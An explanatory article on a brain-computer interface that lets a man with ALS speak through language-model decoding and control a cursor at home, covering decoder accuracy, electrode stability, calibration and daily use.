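| Median time | RNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Phoneme network | 0.77 s | 0.09 s |
| Language models | 1.92 s | 1.62 s |
| Total, all sentences | 2.66 s | 1.79 s |
| Total, under 20 words | 2.07 s | 1.17 s |
| Total, 20 words or more | 6.26 s | 5.18 s |

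Most of the speedup came from the phoneme network, probably because a transformer can process all the steps of a recording in parallel, while an RNN has to work through them in order. The language models also became faster, although nobody had changed them. The researchers think this is probably because the transformer's phonemes were more accurate, so the search had fewer plausible alternatives to explore.

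The language models now account for about 90% of the wait. After a short remark, the pause is just over a second, which is noticeable but tolerable. Harrell often runs several sentences together into one utterance, though, and a five-second pause after a longer utterance gives someone else time to start talking. People who can see the screen can read the words as they appear instead of waiting.

### A voice like his old one

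A text-to-speech program produces the synthetic voice, which is modelled on Harrell's voice before ALS. Such programs learn from recordings how a person sounds and can then say sentences that the person never recorded.

The voice matters a great deal to him. PsyPost's *Unprecedented brain implant allows paralyzed man to completely control his computer* reports that he enjoys watching his wife's eyes when the voice brings back a memory. His daughter barely remembers how he used to talk, and the voice lets him show her.

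The program generates rhythm and emphasis from the text alone, not from Harrell's brain activity. The electrodes pick up some of the missing information, such as how loudly he is trying to speak, but the system loses it when converting brain activity to words. Decoding brain activity directly into sound could preserve more of it. For now, Harrell can also express himself with sound effects, which the team added at his request. They play when he uses certain phrases, such as "sad trombone."

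### How much the language models contribute

Because the system relies so heavily on language models, readers may suspect that the sentences come from the models rather than from the man's brain signals. One way to test this is to run the system without the models.

Khanday and colleagues came close to doing so. The recordings they used come from a public competition, Brain-to-Text '25, and contain 10,948 prompted sentences from 45 sessions. Their network went directly from brain activity to letters. At each step it chose the most likely letter and then applied the collapse rule, with no dictionary or language model to correct the result. It got 23.8% of characters wrong, compared with 30% for the competition's standard RNN. These error rates are for the same sentences the team used to choose the best version of its network, so they may be slightly low.

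The output is often easy to read. For "I like to enjoy my life in the country", the network produced "I like to enjoe my live in the cuntrry." It had no model of English, so those words could have come only from Harrell's brain activity and from what the network had learnt from about 8,000 training sentences. Some of the errors are bad spelling, which a phoneme decoder would avoid. Many others involve the spaces between words. But the network also failed completely on some sentences, producing, for example, "Thon ne lases are pier" for "Some new types of furniture".

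The error rate rose from about 10% of characters in early sessions to 40–45% in later ones. Khanday and colleagues suspect that the signal deteriorated, but a change in how Harrell spoke could also explain the rise. According to *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (2026), the released recordings mix vocalized and silent attempts, and Harrell moved towards silent speech during the study. He speaks faster that way, and his words are harder to decode. Khanday and colleagues do not report the two kinds of speech separately, so their result is weak evidence that the electrodes were failing.

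However, much of the accuracy clearly comes from the language models. On recordings from Willett and colleagues' participant, Olak and colleagues' network got 14.3% of phonemes wrong, a record low for those data, but 25.6% of words. Generating several candidates and rescoring them, partly with a language model, reduced the word errors to 19.4%. An earlier system they compare it with got slightly more phonemes wrong (15.3%) but less than a third as many words (5.8%). That system combined several decoders and relied more heavily on language models.

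Similarly, the review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) concludes that the largest gains in the 2024 contest, which used the same participant's recordings, came from combining different decoders and rescoring their output with language models. The leading entries described in *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) used both methods. For Harrell's recordings, the researchers trained 29 versions of their network and used a large language model to merge the results.

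These are some of the scores Zhang and colleagues report for Harrell's recordings. "Built in" means a pretrained language model is part of the decoder.

| System | Language model | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*, one network | Built in | 11.1% |
| The same, 29 networks merged | Built in, plus another to merge the results | 7.8% |
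| *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* | No external model | 5.2% |
| *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*, phonemes first | Separate, as in Harrell's system | 4.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Built in | 3.6% |

None of these is as accurate as Harrell's own system was with prompted sentences, but the comparison is unfair. The contestants had only about 8,000 sentences for training, and the competition includes his silent speech, which is harder to decode. Their one advantage was that they could wait until each sentence was over and take as long as they needed to process it.

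Better decoding of the brain signal also reduces errors when the language models stay the same. Zhang and colleagues fed phoneme probabilities from two versions of a network into the same language models. The pipeline got about 5.9% of words wrong with the original network and 4.7% wrong with a version they had trained further.

Their most direct test was of a decoder with three language-model components. One drafts a sentence from the brain signal, and another drafts one from the phoneme probabilities. The third, which they call the arbiter, combines the drafts with the brain signal to produce the final sentence. In a validation set of 1,426 of Harrell's sentences, the arbiter got 49 completely right when both drafts were wrong. In 38 of those, picking words from the two drafts could not have produced the correct sentence.

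The arbiter was using information from Harrell's brain that the drafts did not contain, rather than making lucky guesses. When the researchers blanked out the brain signal that the arbiter received directly, all 38 corrections disappeared. They also gave it the signal from a different sentence of the same length, and it lost all 36 of the corrections they tested. A network can fail simply because part of its usual input is missing or wrong, so they trained another version of the arbiter to work from the drafts alone. That version's word error rate was 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points higher.

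The suspicion is therefore mostly wrong about successful sentences. It is more justified when the signal is poor, because the language models will turn almost any string of sounds into words. When Harrell fell asleep with the decoder running, it occasionally detected speech that was not there and produced nonsense sentences. Harrell has also noticed that utterances of about three words or fewer are more likely to be decoded incorrectly, since they give the language models little context.

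The language models also make mistakes harder to spot. Khanday and colleagues' network produced obvious misspellings, so a reader could tell where it had gone wrong, but Harrell's system produces real words even when it makes a mistake. Harrell rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only "mostly correct", and a listener couldn't tell which part he had not said.

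## Keeping the decoder accurate from day to day

A speech decoder learns how the activity at each electrode relates to each speech sound, but that relationship changes as the arrays shift and the tissue around them reacts. An electrode may stop detecting one neuron and start detecting another. A decoder that still relies on last month's patterns will then misidentify some sounds.

The neurons that an implant records can change within days. *The sinusoidal probe*, a paper on a new electrode design, cites a study of monkeys with Utah arrays, the type Harrell has, in which only 57% of the original neurons were stable for a week and 39% for 15 days. Losing one neuron does limited harm to Harrell's decoder, which does not track individual cells.

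Harrell also moved from vocalized to silent attempts, which took less effort. The *Peer Review File* compares the two in eight research sessions. The array in area 55b responded more strongly to silent attempts and the one in dorsal 6v to vocalized attempts, while the other two arrays gave mixed results. His brain activity also varies with how alert he is.

### How long the electrodes kept working

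Card and colleagues counted an electrode as active if it registered at least two probable spikes a second while Harrell was speaking, about 20 times the rate that random noise would produce. More than 90% of the electrodes on each array kept meeting this threshold for over 19 months, although the dorsal 6v array occasionally had fewer active electrodes than the others. The team also filmed Harrell using the speech decoder on day 874, more than six months after the reported data end.

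Most earlier participants had far fewer working electrodes than Harrell. Hahn, Stein and colleagues (2025) applied almost the same test to 20 arrays in *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants* and found that an average of 35.6% of electrodes were active. That share fell slowly, from 41% in the first three months of recording to 34% in the last three, and participants had their arrays for an average of 2.8 years. Harrell's arrays therefore stand out mainly for how many electrodes worked at the start.

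Nobody knows why his arrays did so well. They are newer than the arrays in that analysis, they sit in a different part of the motor cortex, and their tips are coated with iridium oxide instead of platinum. Hahn and colleagues could not explain the large differences among their participants either, but they suggest surgical technique, manufacturing and the brain's reaction to the implant as possible causes.

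Array lifetimes also vary widely. Across 55 Utah arrays, nearly all of them in monkeys, recordings lasted an average of 622 days and ranged from 44 days to almost nine years. Some ended because of an infection, a broken connector or the end of an experiment, so the average understates how long the electrodes themselves can last. Harrell's arrays had passed that average by day 678 with little sign of decline.

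ALS damages the motor cortex, which could in principle weaken the signal. Six of the 14 participants in the BrainGate analysis had the disease, and Hahn and colleagues found no clear relationship between how many of their electrodes were active and how much they could still move or speak. Movement decoding could be tracked over time in three of the six, and its quality did not appear to decline. But none of them had lost all voluntary movement, so it is still unknown whether the signal weakens in the last stage of the disease.

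### Whether the pattern stayed the same

An electrode can stay active while the neurons around it change. To check for this, Card and colleagues measured the percentage change in spike-band power at each electrode when Harrell went from resting to speaking. They then used cosine similarity to compare each array's 64 daily percentages between days.

Cosine similarity measures how closely the patterns in two lists of numbers match. It is calculated by multiplying the lists item by item, adding up the products, and dividing the total by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squares. A result of 1 means the patterns are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

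Suppose an array had only three electrodes, and their power rose by 30%, 10% and 20% during speech. If the increases were 15%, 5% and 10% on a later day, the similarity would be 1, because the pattern is the same at half the strength. If the first two electrodes instead swapped their original values, giving 10%, 30% and 20%, the similarity would be 1,000 ÷ 1,400, or 0.71.

For the three arrays that responded clearly to speech, average similarity stayed above 0.6 even between days more than 18 months apart. The *Peer Review File* gives exact values for four days spread over the study:

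| Array | Days 25 and 242 | Days 242 and 460 | Days 460 and 678 | Days 25 and 678 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55b | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Ventral 6v | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Area 4 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Dorsal 6v | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.14 | −0.05 |

The dorsal 6v array scores close to zero because it carries little speech signal, so it has no strong speech pattern to preserve. The other three arrays were most stable in the last seven months, possibly because the tissue had settled or Harrell's way of speaking had become more consistent.

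These values are high, but the signals could still have changed in ways that matter to a decoder. In the three-electrode example, two electrodes traded places completely and the similarity was still 0.71. The measure also averages over everything Harrell said in a day, so it can show that the same parts of an array kept responding to speech, but the difference in neural activity between a K and a T could have changed without affecting it much.

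Hahn and colleagues used a more specific measure for cursor control, based on how each electrode responded to different directions of movement. On 8 of the 11 arrays they tested, the correlation between days was above 0.6 within a month. A response to particular directions can change more easily than a general response to speaking, so this result is not comparable with Harrell's 18 months.

### Why not leave the decoder alone?

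If the signal is stable enough, a decoder might not need updating. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, Luo, Angrick and colleagues (2023) tested this with a 61-year-old man with ALS who had electrode grids on the surface of his brain. He could still speak, but slowly and not very intelligibly. His decoder recognised six spoken commands: up, down, left, right, enter and back.

The researchers trained their decoder on 300 examples of each command, recorded between 77 and 120 days after surgery. They then left it unchanged and tested it from day 194 to day 285. The man used the commands to move around a board of 32 options, choosing his own targets. The median accuracy was 90.6%, compared with about 16% for random guessing, and it showed no significant trend over the three months. He could also operate a lamp, a radio and a television application, with a median accuracy of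 86.5%.

Luo and colleagues attribute much of this stability to the type of signal. Each contact on a surface grid picks up the combined activity of many neurons, so changes in a few of them make little difference.

Freezing the decoder makes this a more direct test of stability than anything reported for Harrell, whose decoder kept changing. But choosing between six commands is far easier than decoding open speech. The 35 main test sessions also averaged just under five minutes each, for a total of less than three hours. After Harrell began using his system independently, he averaged 9.5 hours on each day he used it.

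An error rate of nearly one in ten would also be a nuisance for someone who needed the commands all day. Luo and colleagues suggest that a user could use a stable decoder with a few commands to start calibrating a more powerful but less stable one.

### Updating the decoder in the background

Harrell's team chose to keep updating the decoder while he used it. Each update is a form of fine-tuning, which makes small adjustments to a network that has already learnt from a large amount of data. It works in the same way for the recurrent network and for the transformer that replaced it:

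1. **Collecting sentences.** As in the main training, the software uses prompted sentences and sentences from Harrell's own conversations that he has confirmed as correct.
2. **Setting up the day.** Once it has five or six new sentences, the software creates a new set of day-specific adjustments for the network.
3. **Splitting the data.** Each new sentence has a 67% chance of going into the training set and a 33% chance of being kept back as a test. After 30 sentences, about 20 would be for training and 10 for testing.
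4. **Mixing in earlier days.** The network trains on batches of 64 sentences, drawn from the current day and three earlier days chosen at random.
5. **Checking the result.** Training runs in rounds of ten batches. The software keeps an updated version of the network only if it does better on the test sentences.

The network trains on up to 500 batches in a session, roughly a thousandth of the number used to train the transformer initially. The adjustments become smaller as training proceeds.

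The training data includes earlier days because a handful of new sentences covers only a small part of English. A network trained on those alone could become very good at them and worse at everything else. The test sentences guard against the same problem, since a network that has only memorised its training sentences should not improve on others. Early in the day, though, the test may include only two or three sentences, so a poor update could pass by luck.

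In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers offer several reasons why the system stayed accurate. The signals were quite stable, at least over weeks. Harrell also has 256 electrodes, while most earlier participants had 96 or 128, so a change at one electrode affects a smaller share of the data. The decoder is also a large network trained on data from many days, and the team's earlier work in monkeys suggested this would make it less sensitive to changes in the signal. The study did not test these factors separately, so it cannot show how accurate the system would have been without the background updates.

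### Why Harrell's ratings matter

After each sentence, Harrell normally rates how accurately the system decoded it. The software depends on these ratings because they are its only evidence of what he meant to say. He rated about two-thirds of his sentences as fully correct, some after fixing mistakes on the screen, so there is usually plenty of training data.

Marking a wrong sentence as correct can train the network to repeat the mistake. Suppose Harrell tries to say "cats", the screen shows "cat", and he marks the sentence as correct. The software pairs his brain activity for "cats" with the phonemes for "cat", and training makes the network more likely to leave out the final S. If the sentence goes into the test set instead, the software will favour versions of the network that make the same mistake. So the team asked him to mark a sentence as correct only if every word was right, including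 plurals.

The opposite mistake, marking a correct sentence as incorrect, is much less harmful because the software only loses one training example. Confusing "air" with "heir" should do no harm, because the network learns only the phonemes.

The researchers told Harrell that false "correct" ratings could make the decoder worse, so he had good reason to be careful. He estimates that he presses the wrong button on less than 1% of sentences. The team had no independent way to check his estimate, but occasional mistakes should have little effect among so many correctly labelled sentences.

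A bigger weakness is that the decoder learns mainly from sentences it already gets right. If it often misses a word, few sentences containing that word will qualify for training. Corrections help, because a corrected sentence presumably qualifies once Harrell rates it as correct. In a written interview in the supplement to the paper by Card and colleagues, he says he checks whether a sentence with one mistake can be fixed, and has done so every time since the researchers told him how important it was. He usually skips badly garbled sentences, so the decoder learns little from them.

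### What Harrell still has to do

Harrell can start the day with up to 20 prompted sentences or skip them. At his usual speed, 20 sentences averaging ten words each would take him about four minutes. Even if he skips them, each session begins with the few repeated words that the software needs for its signal processing.

Prompted sentences are useful on days when the decoder performs poorly. If it gets few sentences right, Harrell has few to confirm, so the background updates have little data when they are most needed. A prompted sentence provides a correct label however badly the system decodes it.

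This is a small burden compared with systems that need full training every day. But the researchers also periodically retrained the whole network on the growing collection of recordings and installed the new versions, so the original decoder did not have to stay accurate for the entire study through background updates alone.

### The bug on day 412

On day 412, the team found and fixed what the supplement calls a major bug in the code that ran the background updates. The decoder's accuracy in Harrell's everyday use improved immediately.

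Card and colleagues do not describe the bug or say when it first appeared. Harrell had been using the system without researchers since day 281, so the bug could have affected up to 131 of his 397 days of independent use. He kept using the system during that time, which suggests that a fault in the updates can make the decoder less accurate without making it unusable. Such a fault is easy to miss in a home where nobody knows how accurate the decoder should be.

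Harrell rated a higher proportion of sentences as correct in later months, but some of that improvement came from fixing the software bug. The rising accuracy is therefore poor evidence about whether his brain signals were stable.

### Drowsiness and false speech

The nonsense sentences that appeared while Harrell was asleep led the team to study how alertness affected the system. In one research session, they recorded his brain activity while he was awake, trying to fall asleep, sleepy and asleep. Spike-band power differed significantly between these states.

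The researchers then looked for the same effect in his everyday use. They had no direct measure of sleep at home, so they classed him as tired or asleep when the eye tracker had not detected his gaze for at least two minutes. This gave them 139,364 sentences from when he was alert and 3,714 "sentences" (2.6% of the total) from when he was probably tired or asleep. On 37% of days, there were at least five of the latter.

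Some of those 3,714 may have been real speech. Harrell says in the supplement that he sometimes moves his chair too far from the eye tracker for it to work, and turns off the rating feature when he does. The eye-tracking rule could wrongly count those times as sleep.

The team also tested whether decoding got worse when spike-band power was low. Because they did not know what Harrell had meant to say, they compared the phonemes from the neural network with those in the final sentence chosen by the language models. A large difference suggests that the network's output was poor and needed a lot of correction. On the example day they show, the difference tended to be larger when spike-band power was lower, when he also seemed less alert.

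This is consistent with tiredness making speech harder to decode, but false detections could produce the same result. When Harrell is asleep and not trying to speak, the power is low and the phonemes are meaningless, so the language models have to make many changes to produce a sentence. A fairer test would compare only sentences he actually tried to say. Harrell says that accuracy stays high and varies little from day to day, and that he doesn't save particular conversations for times when the decoder is working well.

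False sentences should not damage the decoder, because the software trains only on sentences Harrell confirms, and he cannot confirm them while he is asleep. They can still fill the screen with things he never said. From day 484, he could turn speech detection off, and on day 561 the team added an animation that moves whenever speech detection is triggered.

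## Moving a computer cursor with the same implant

Decoded speech gave Harrell text, but using a computer also requires opening programs, choosing a text box and clicking "send". From day 147, the system could type his sentences into his own computer as if it were a Bluetooth keyboard, but he still needed the head mouse or another person to position the pointer. In his essay with Card, Harrell calls speech "only half of the puzzle" because he needed a mouse to work independently. On day 358, the team connected a cursor decoder to his computer, and he then used it for an average of two hours a day.

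### Why the result was a surprise

Most cursor BCIs record from the upper part of the precentral gyrus, often from an area called the hand knob, while the user attempts or imagines arm and hand movements. Speech BCIs usually record from further down. Surgeons can put electrodes in both places, but not in every patient. Singer-Clark and colleagues describe a seemingly difficult choice between optimising for computer control or for speech, and Harrell's surgeons had chosen speech.

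Earlier studies had found some speech activity in the hand area of the brain and some hand activity in the speech area, but nobody knew whether the speech area contained enough hand activity to control a cursor. According to UC Davis' *Engineers, Neurosurgeons Help Restore Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, Harrell's was the first BCI to support both speech and cursor control. David Brandman, the neurosurgeon who leads the research with Stavisky, says the result has influenced how several companies design their trials.

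The steering signal comes mainly from the dorsal 6v array, so if a surgeon missed that area in another patient, the implant might decode speech well but control a cursor poorly. In tests on recordings, decoders that used only one of the other arrays had an average direction error of at least 61 degrees, where 90 would be chance. Clicking depends less on exact placement, since all four arrays picked up a usable click signal.

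### What Harrell tries to do

The researchers first asked Harrell to try to move his right hand as if it were holding a mouse, and to squeeze his right fist to click. Over time he stopped thinking about his hand. He calls his method "intuition" and once told the team, "I have to use The Force." He does not steer by thinking the words "left" and "right".

This makes it hard to say what the decoder is detecting. Harrell may still be producing hand commands without noticing, or the cortex may represent an intended direction not tied to any body part. In early sessions he moved his head along with the cursor, a habit from the head mouse, and found it uncomfortable to stop. The cursor still worked when he later relaxed his head against the headrest, so visible head movements were probably not driving it. Singer-Clark and colleagues avoid ranking the movements he imagined, because he may not always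 have followed the instructions.

### Steering

Every 10 milliseconds, the decoder estimates the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity, and the software moves the cursor accordingly. Harrell watches the cursor and corrects its course as it moves.

The first version was a linear decoder. It multiplied each of the 512 features by a weight and added up the results, once for each direction. To prevent jitter, it then blended the new estimate with the previous velocity:

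new velocity = α × previous velocity + (1 − α) × speed setting × velocity estimated from the brain data

The team set α at about 0.9. If Harrell suddenly changed direction, the cursor would be 65% of the way to its new velocity after 100 milliseconds and 88% of the way after 200. A higher α would make the path smoother but the turns slower.

A mouse pointer also has to cross the screen quickly and stop on a tiny button. The software therefore made fast movements faster and slow ones slower:

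final speed = r × (decoded speed ÷ r)^p

Here r is the speed that stays the same, and p controls how strongly other speeds change. On day 468, r was 0.05 screen heights per second and p was 1.5. A decoded speed of 0.2 became 0.05 × 4^1.5, or 0.4, twice as fast. A speed of 0.0125 was halved. Harrell can adjust the overall speed himself and usually keeps it a little below the default.

### Clicking

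A separate linear decoder classifies each 10-millisecond bin as "click" or "no click". A single bin is too unreliable to act on, so the software clicks only if enough of the seven bins in a 70-millisecond window are classified as "click". In the research sessions the threshold was 80%, or at least six of the seven. After each click, the software ignored further clicks for one second.

Harrell can change this threshold through a sensitivity setting. According to the *Peer Review File*, he often raised the sensitivity by one step at the start of the day and then left it there. One step lowers the threshold to 60%, or five bins out of seven, which makes clicking easier but accidental clicks more likely.

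### Speaking while steering

Because both decoders use the same patch of brain, speaking can disturb the cursor. To measure this, Singer-Clark and colleagues had Harrell move the cursor to targets and say a word whenever he heard a beep. He took a median of 4.5 seconds to select a target when he spoke and about 3.5 seconds when he did not. Hearing the beep did not slow him down when he had been told to stay silent, so the beep itself did not cause the delay.

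Earlier research with electrodes in the hand area had found no such interference, so this is a disadvantage of using speech cortex. In tests on recordings, leaving out the electrodes that responded to speech did not fix it. This matters little in practice, though, because Harrell can alternate between speaking and moving the cursor, much as other people switch between keyboard and mouse.

### The calibration game

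The speech decoder learns from sentences that Harrell confirms. The cursor decoder has no such feedback, because in everyday use the software has no record of where he is trying to move the cursor. It learns instead from a game in which the target is known.

The original game had eight targets in a circle and a ninth in the centre. One target turned green, Harrell tried to move the cursor to it, and then the centre target turned green. At first the computer moved the cursor by itself while he attempted the same movement. Every two or three seconds, the software fitted a new decoder to the data collected so far. It also repeatedly measured the angle between the direction the decoder estimated and the direction of the target. When the average error fell below 80 degrees, control began to shift from the computer to Harrell, and at 60 degrees he was steering alone.

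The computer also clicked for him at first, once the cursor had been on a target for 1.5 seconds. It stopped doing this when the click decoder would have selected at least seven of the last eight targets, with no more than four clicks elsewhere.

Harrell first tried the cursor on day 39. He had full control of its movement after 34 seconds and reached his first target unaided after 40 seconds. The session did not include clicking.

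On day 621, the team replaced the circle with smaller targets of varying size that could appear anywhere on the screen, which made the game more like using a real computer. Harrell starts the game himself when he notices his control getting worse, and leaves it by looking at a corner of the screen.

### The decoder introduced on day 654

The linear decoder had to relearn its weights each day. On day 654, Card and colleagues replaced it with a recurrent neural network trained on up to 44 earlier calibration sessions. The new network is much smaller than the speech network, with two layers of 64 units, and uses only the spike-band power from each electrode.

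The new network's weights stay fixed during the game. Harrell still plays it every day because the software needs current averages to put the brain signals on a common scale and because the click decoder is still trained from scratch.

| Average time | Linear decoder | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| To gain control on a new day | 2.0 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Total calibration per day | 16.9 minutes | 9.2 minutes |

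Harrell told the team he had noticed the difference. But the figures for the new network cover at most 25 days, because the reported data end on day 678. Part of the reduction in total time may also have come from the option to calibrate steering and clicking separately. According to the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor*, he had had that option since day 612; before then, he had to calibrate both. The option does not as easily explain why he gained control faster each morning.

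Card and colleagues say that the new network performed at least as well as the old decoder, based on how quickly he selected targets in the calibration game. They report no separate test of its precision.

### Bits per second

The precision test uses a grid of squares. One square turns green, and Harrell has ten seconds to move the cursor there and click. Selecting the wrong square counts as an error.

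Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, scored this test in bits per second, which combines speed, accuracy and the number of choices:

bits per second = (correct selections − wrong selections) × log₂(N − 1) ÷ seconds

N is the number of squares. Because of the logarithm, a correct selection counts for more when there are more squares to choose from. Each wrong selection cancels a correct one, much as a typing mistake requires an extra press of the backspace key.

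A 14 × 14 grid has 196 squares, and log₂(195) is 7.61. If Harrell made 81 selections in three minutes, 75 right and 6 wrong, his net total would be 69 and his score would be 69 × 7.61 ÷ 180, or 2.92 bits per second. His actual average on this grid was 2.90.

Across all the brain-control tests, which used two grid sizes, he selected the correct square in 93% of 1,263 attempts and never ran out of time. Almost all the misplaced clicks landed within half a square of the target, so his errors came mostly from imprecise steering rather than unintended clicks.

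Harrell's cursor is good enough for daily work, but it isn't the fastest. Card and colleagues call his 2.90 comparable to results from the hand area. The three people in the 2017 study averaged 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 on a 6 × 6 grid, where Harrell scored 1.67, and the best of the three reached 4.16 on a 9 × 9 grid. The 6 × 6 comparison is probably too harsh on Harrell, because he took those tests before the team improved his speed settings. Comparing his 2.90 with their 6 × 6 scores is too generous, though. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces* describes a 12-day experiment with a dense grid of surface electrodes, in which one participant reached 4.15 with 255 targets.

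### Brain control or eye gaze

The journal's reviewers asked for a direct comparison between the neural cursor and the eye tracker, so the team had Harrell repeat the grid test with his eyes. The average time per net correct selection is log₂(N − 1) divided by the score. For example, with brain control on the 14 × 14 grid, it is 7.61 ÷ 2.90, or 2.6 seconds.

| Grid | Width of each square | Control | Bits per second | Seconds per net correct selection |
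|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | 2.0 cm | Brain | 2.90 | 2.6 |
| 14 × 14 | 2.0 cm | Gaze | 0.80 | 9.5 |
| 6 × 6 | 4.5 cm | Brain | 1.67 | 3.1 |
| 6 × 6 | 4.5 cm | Gaze | 2.59 | 2.0 |

Wrong selections, each of which cancels a correct one, probably explain much of the low score. Someone who selects a square every two seconds but gets only three out of five right has one net correct selection after ten seconds. The 9.5 seconds is therefore not the time his eyes took to find a square.

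Brain control seems to have been faster on small squares than on large ones, which may be because the small-square tests used the improved speed settings. With those settings, he might have come closer to his gaze score on the large squares. On the small squares, brain control was more than three times as fast as gaze control, and differences between the sessions are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

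Gaze works well for large buttons, but the neural cursor is better for small ones. The manufacturer gives the eye tracker's accuracy as 0.45 degrees in ideal conditions, which is an error of about half a centimetre for someone sitting 65 cm from the screen. Many of the buttons on an ordinary computer are about that wide.

Harrell uses both eye tracking and the neural cursor. The BCI has its own monitor above his computer screens, with large round buttons that he selects by looking at them for half a second to a second. The software pulls his gaze point towards the centre of a nearby button, so he does not have to aim exactly. One of these buttons switches on the neural cursor, which he then uses on his own computer. Since day 565, the cursor has paused whenever he looks back at the BCI monitor, which prevents stray clicks.

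Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues (2026) report in *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface for a Speech and Cursor Brain-Computer Interface* that he used the neural cursor for at least 460 hours, 11.5% of a total of more than 4,000. They also found that it worked better than gaze in poor lighting or at an awkward viewing angle. On day 668 the team added a way to move his computer's pointer by gaze, so he can choose between the two methods there too.

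### If gaze control fails

One reviewer asked the team to list its reliance on eye tracking as a limitation, because gaze control often fails in late-stage ALS. Peracha and colleagues, however, write that eye movements often survive even then, though they note that irregular eye movements make eye trackers difficult for some users to operate.

The researchers replied that the system does not depend on gaze, because the neural cursor has been able to operate the whole BCI interface since day 486. Harrell's eye control had not declined during the study, and he preferred gaze because he was already looking at the screen. They predict that he could use the cursor if he lost his eye control. The paper's published list of limitations does not mention eye tracking.

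Their answer is plausible, but Harrell has not had to test it. He operated the BCI's menus almost entirely by gaze, and even in the team's video of him navigating them with the neural cursor, he first uses his eyes to turn it on. Someone without reliable gaze would need the system to start in cursor mode, or a care partner to switch it on with an ordinary mouse, which has been possible since day 563. They would also need another way to start and leave the calibration game. These are mostly software problems. A harder problem is that the user must still see the screen well enough to steer the cursor, just as they must to read decoded sentences.

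## Running the system at home without researchers

Harrell's care partners, the relatives and assistants trained to connect the equipment, began switching the system on for him on day 281. By day 358, when the team connected the cursor to his own computer, he no longer needed a researcher in the house to use the implant.

### From morning to night

Harrell and Card describe how a typical day begins. Harrell gets out of bed, transfers to his wheelchair and goes to his desk. His wife starts the computers and cleans the skin around the two pedestals on his head. She takes the caps off the pedestals, fits a headstage (the unit that picks up the signals from the arrays) to each one and plugs both headstages into the machine, which Harrell calls getting "plugged into the matrix".

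The cart holds four computers. One controls the recording, another extracts the spikes and power from the raw signal, a third runs the decoders and draws the screen, and the fourth runs the language models. Once a care partner turns on the power, the software starts everything else.

Harrell and his care partners told Card and colleagues that the daily setup takes about 20 minutes. Harrell also spends around five minutes on calibration exercises and less than 30 seconds on a separate routine for the eye tracker. After that, he has used the system for up to 19 hours without anyone touching the equipment. At the end of the day, a care partner shuts the system down and disconnects him.

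The cart usually stands in his bedroom or living room. Card and colleagues mention in the *Peer Review File* that he has also used the system throughout his home, even on the balcony. The cart is too bulky to take any further.

### What "independent" means

In this study, independent use means that no researcher has to be present. Harrell still needs a care partner every day, because he cannot connect the cables or clean the pedestals himself. The care partners start the system and Harrell operates it, so The Next Web's article is wrong to say that his home care team operates it.

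Peracha and colleagues, who describe the design of the interface, surveyed the participant three times at six-month intervals. He rated his independence while using the system at 4 or 5 out of 5. His average score was 1, the lowest possible, for setting up the system without a caregiver, and 2.3 for completing tasks without one. The second score is hard to reconcile with his comment that he "can do it all by myself" once the system is running. He may have been thinking of physical jobs when he gave it, such as moving the monitor back into view.

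An engineering team also supported Harrell throughout. The supplement by Card and colleagues lists 25 changes to the system between day 295 and day 654, about one every two weeks, ranging from a new font to a new speech decoder. The researchers checked in with him twice a week, exchanged messages with him in between, and held research sessions at his home up to twice a week. On day 412, the team fixed faulty background updates, the kind of problem a family could not have solved alone. The study therefore shows that a household can run the system from day to day, but not that it could do so for a year without technical support.

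### The permission that changed on day 281

Until day 281, the trial's investigational device exemption required a member of the research team to be present whenever Harrell used the implant, so he used it in only two to four sessions a week.

An amendment to the permit then allowed his care partners to connect and disconnect the system without a researcher. The team had also automated startup and shutdown and, according to NIH, taught the care partners to set up the system. Since the surgery was in July 2023, day 281 fell in April or May 2024.

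Card and colleagues told the reviewers that the permit received a "Humanitarian Exemption", but the published paper mentions only an amendment. Neither is approval for general sale, and UC Davis Health still labels the device investigational.

When a researcher had to be present, Harrell used the system about one day in three, for an average of 3.7 hours. Once it could run without one, he used it nearly every day, for an average of 9.5 hours.

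| | Days 25 to 281 | Days 281 to 678 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period | 256 days | 397 days |
| Days with use | 80 (31%) | 364 (92%) |
| Average per day of use | 3.7 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Estimated total | 296 hours | 3,458 hours |
| Estimated average over all days | 1.2 hours | 8.7 hours |

Card and colleagues report the averages, the 364 days of independent use and the total of 444 days, which leaves 80 earlier days. The hours estimated from the rounded averages add up to 3,754, which is 47 fewer than the 3,801 in the paper. Rounding explains only part of that gap, so the averages may cover a slightly different set of days. Still, roughly 3,500 of the 3,801 hours, or about 92%, must have come after researchers stopped attending.

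In its 2024 paper, the team reported about 248 hours of personal use by day 244, which fits well with the earlier estimate of 296 hours by day 281.

About 300 of the 3,800 hours were supervised, so the 2026 paper's abstract is slightly wrong to describe them all as use with no researchers present. The Next Web's figure of more than five hours a day is correct as an average over the whole study, but Harrell used the system far less than that before the change and far more afterwards.

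Peracha and colleagues report an average of 10 hours a day over 22 months. That average can only apply to days of use after the change, since 10 hours every day for 22 months would exceed 6,600 hours, and they report just over 4,000. Harrell gave a similar estimate of 70 hours a week in Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use* in August 2024, a few months after the change. The average for the independent period is about 61 hours a week.

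Harrell did not use the implant on 33 of the 397 days. The researchers treated his reasons as private and did not record them, though they mention that he was sometimes travelling or chose not to use it.

### Hours switched on and hours in use

The system ran for 3,801 hours in personal sessions, including times when Harrell was not using it. He might have been watching a video or reading an article.

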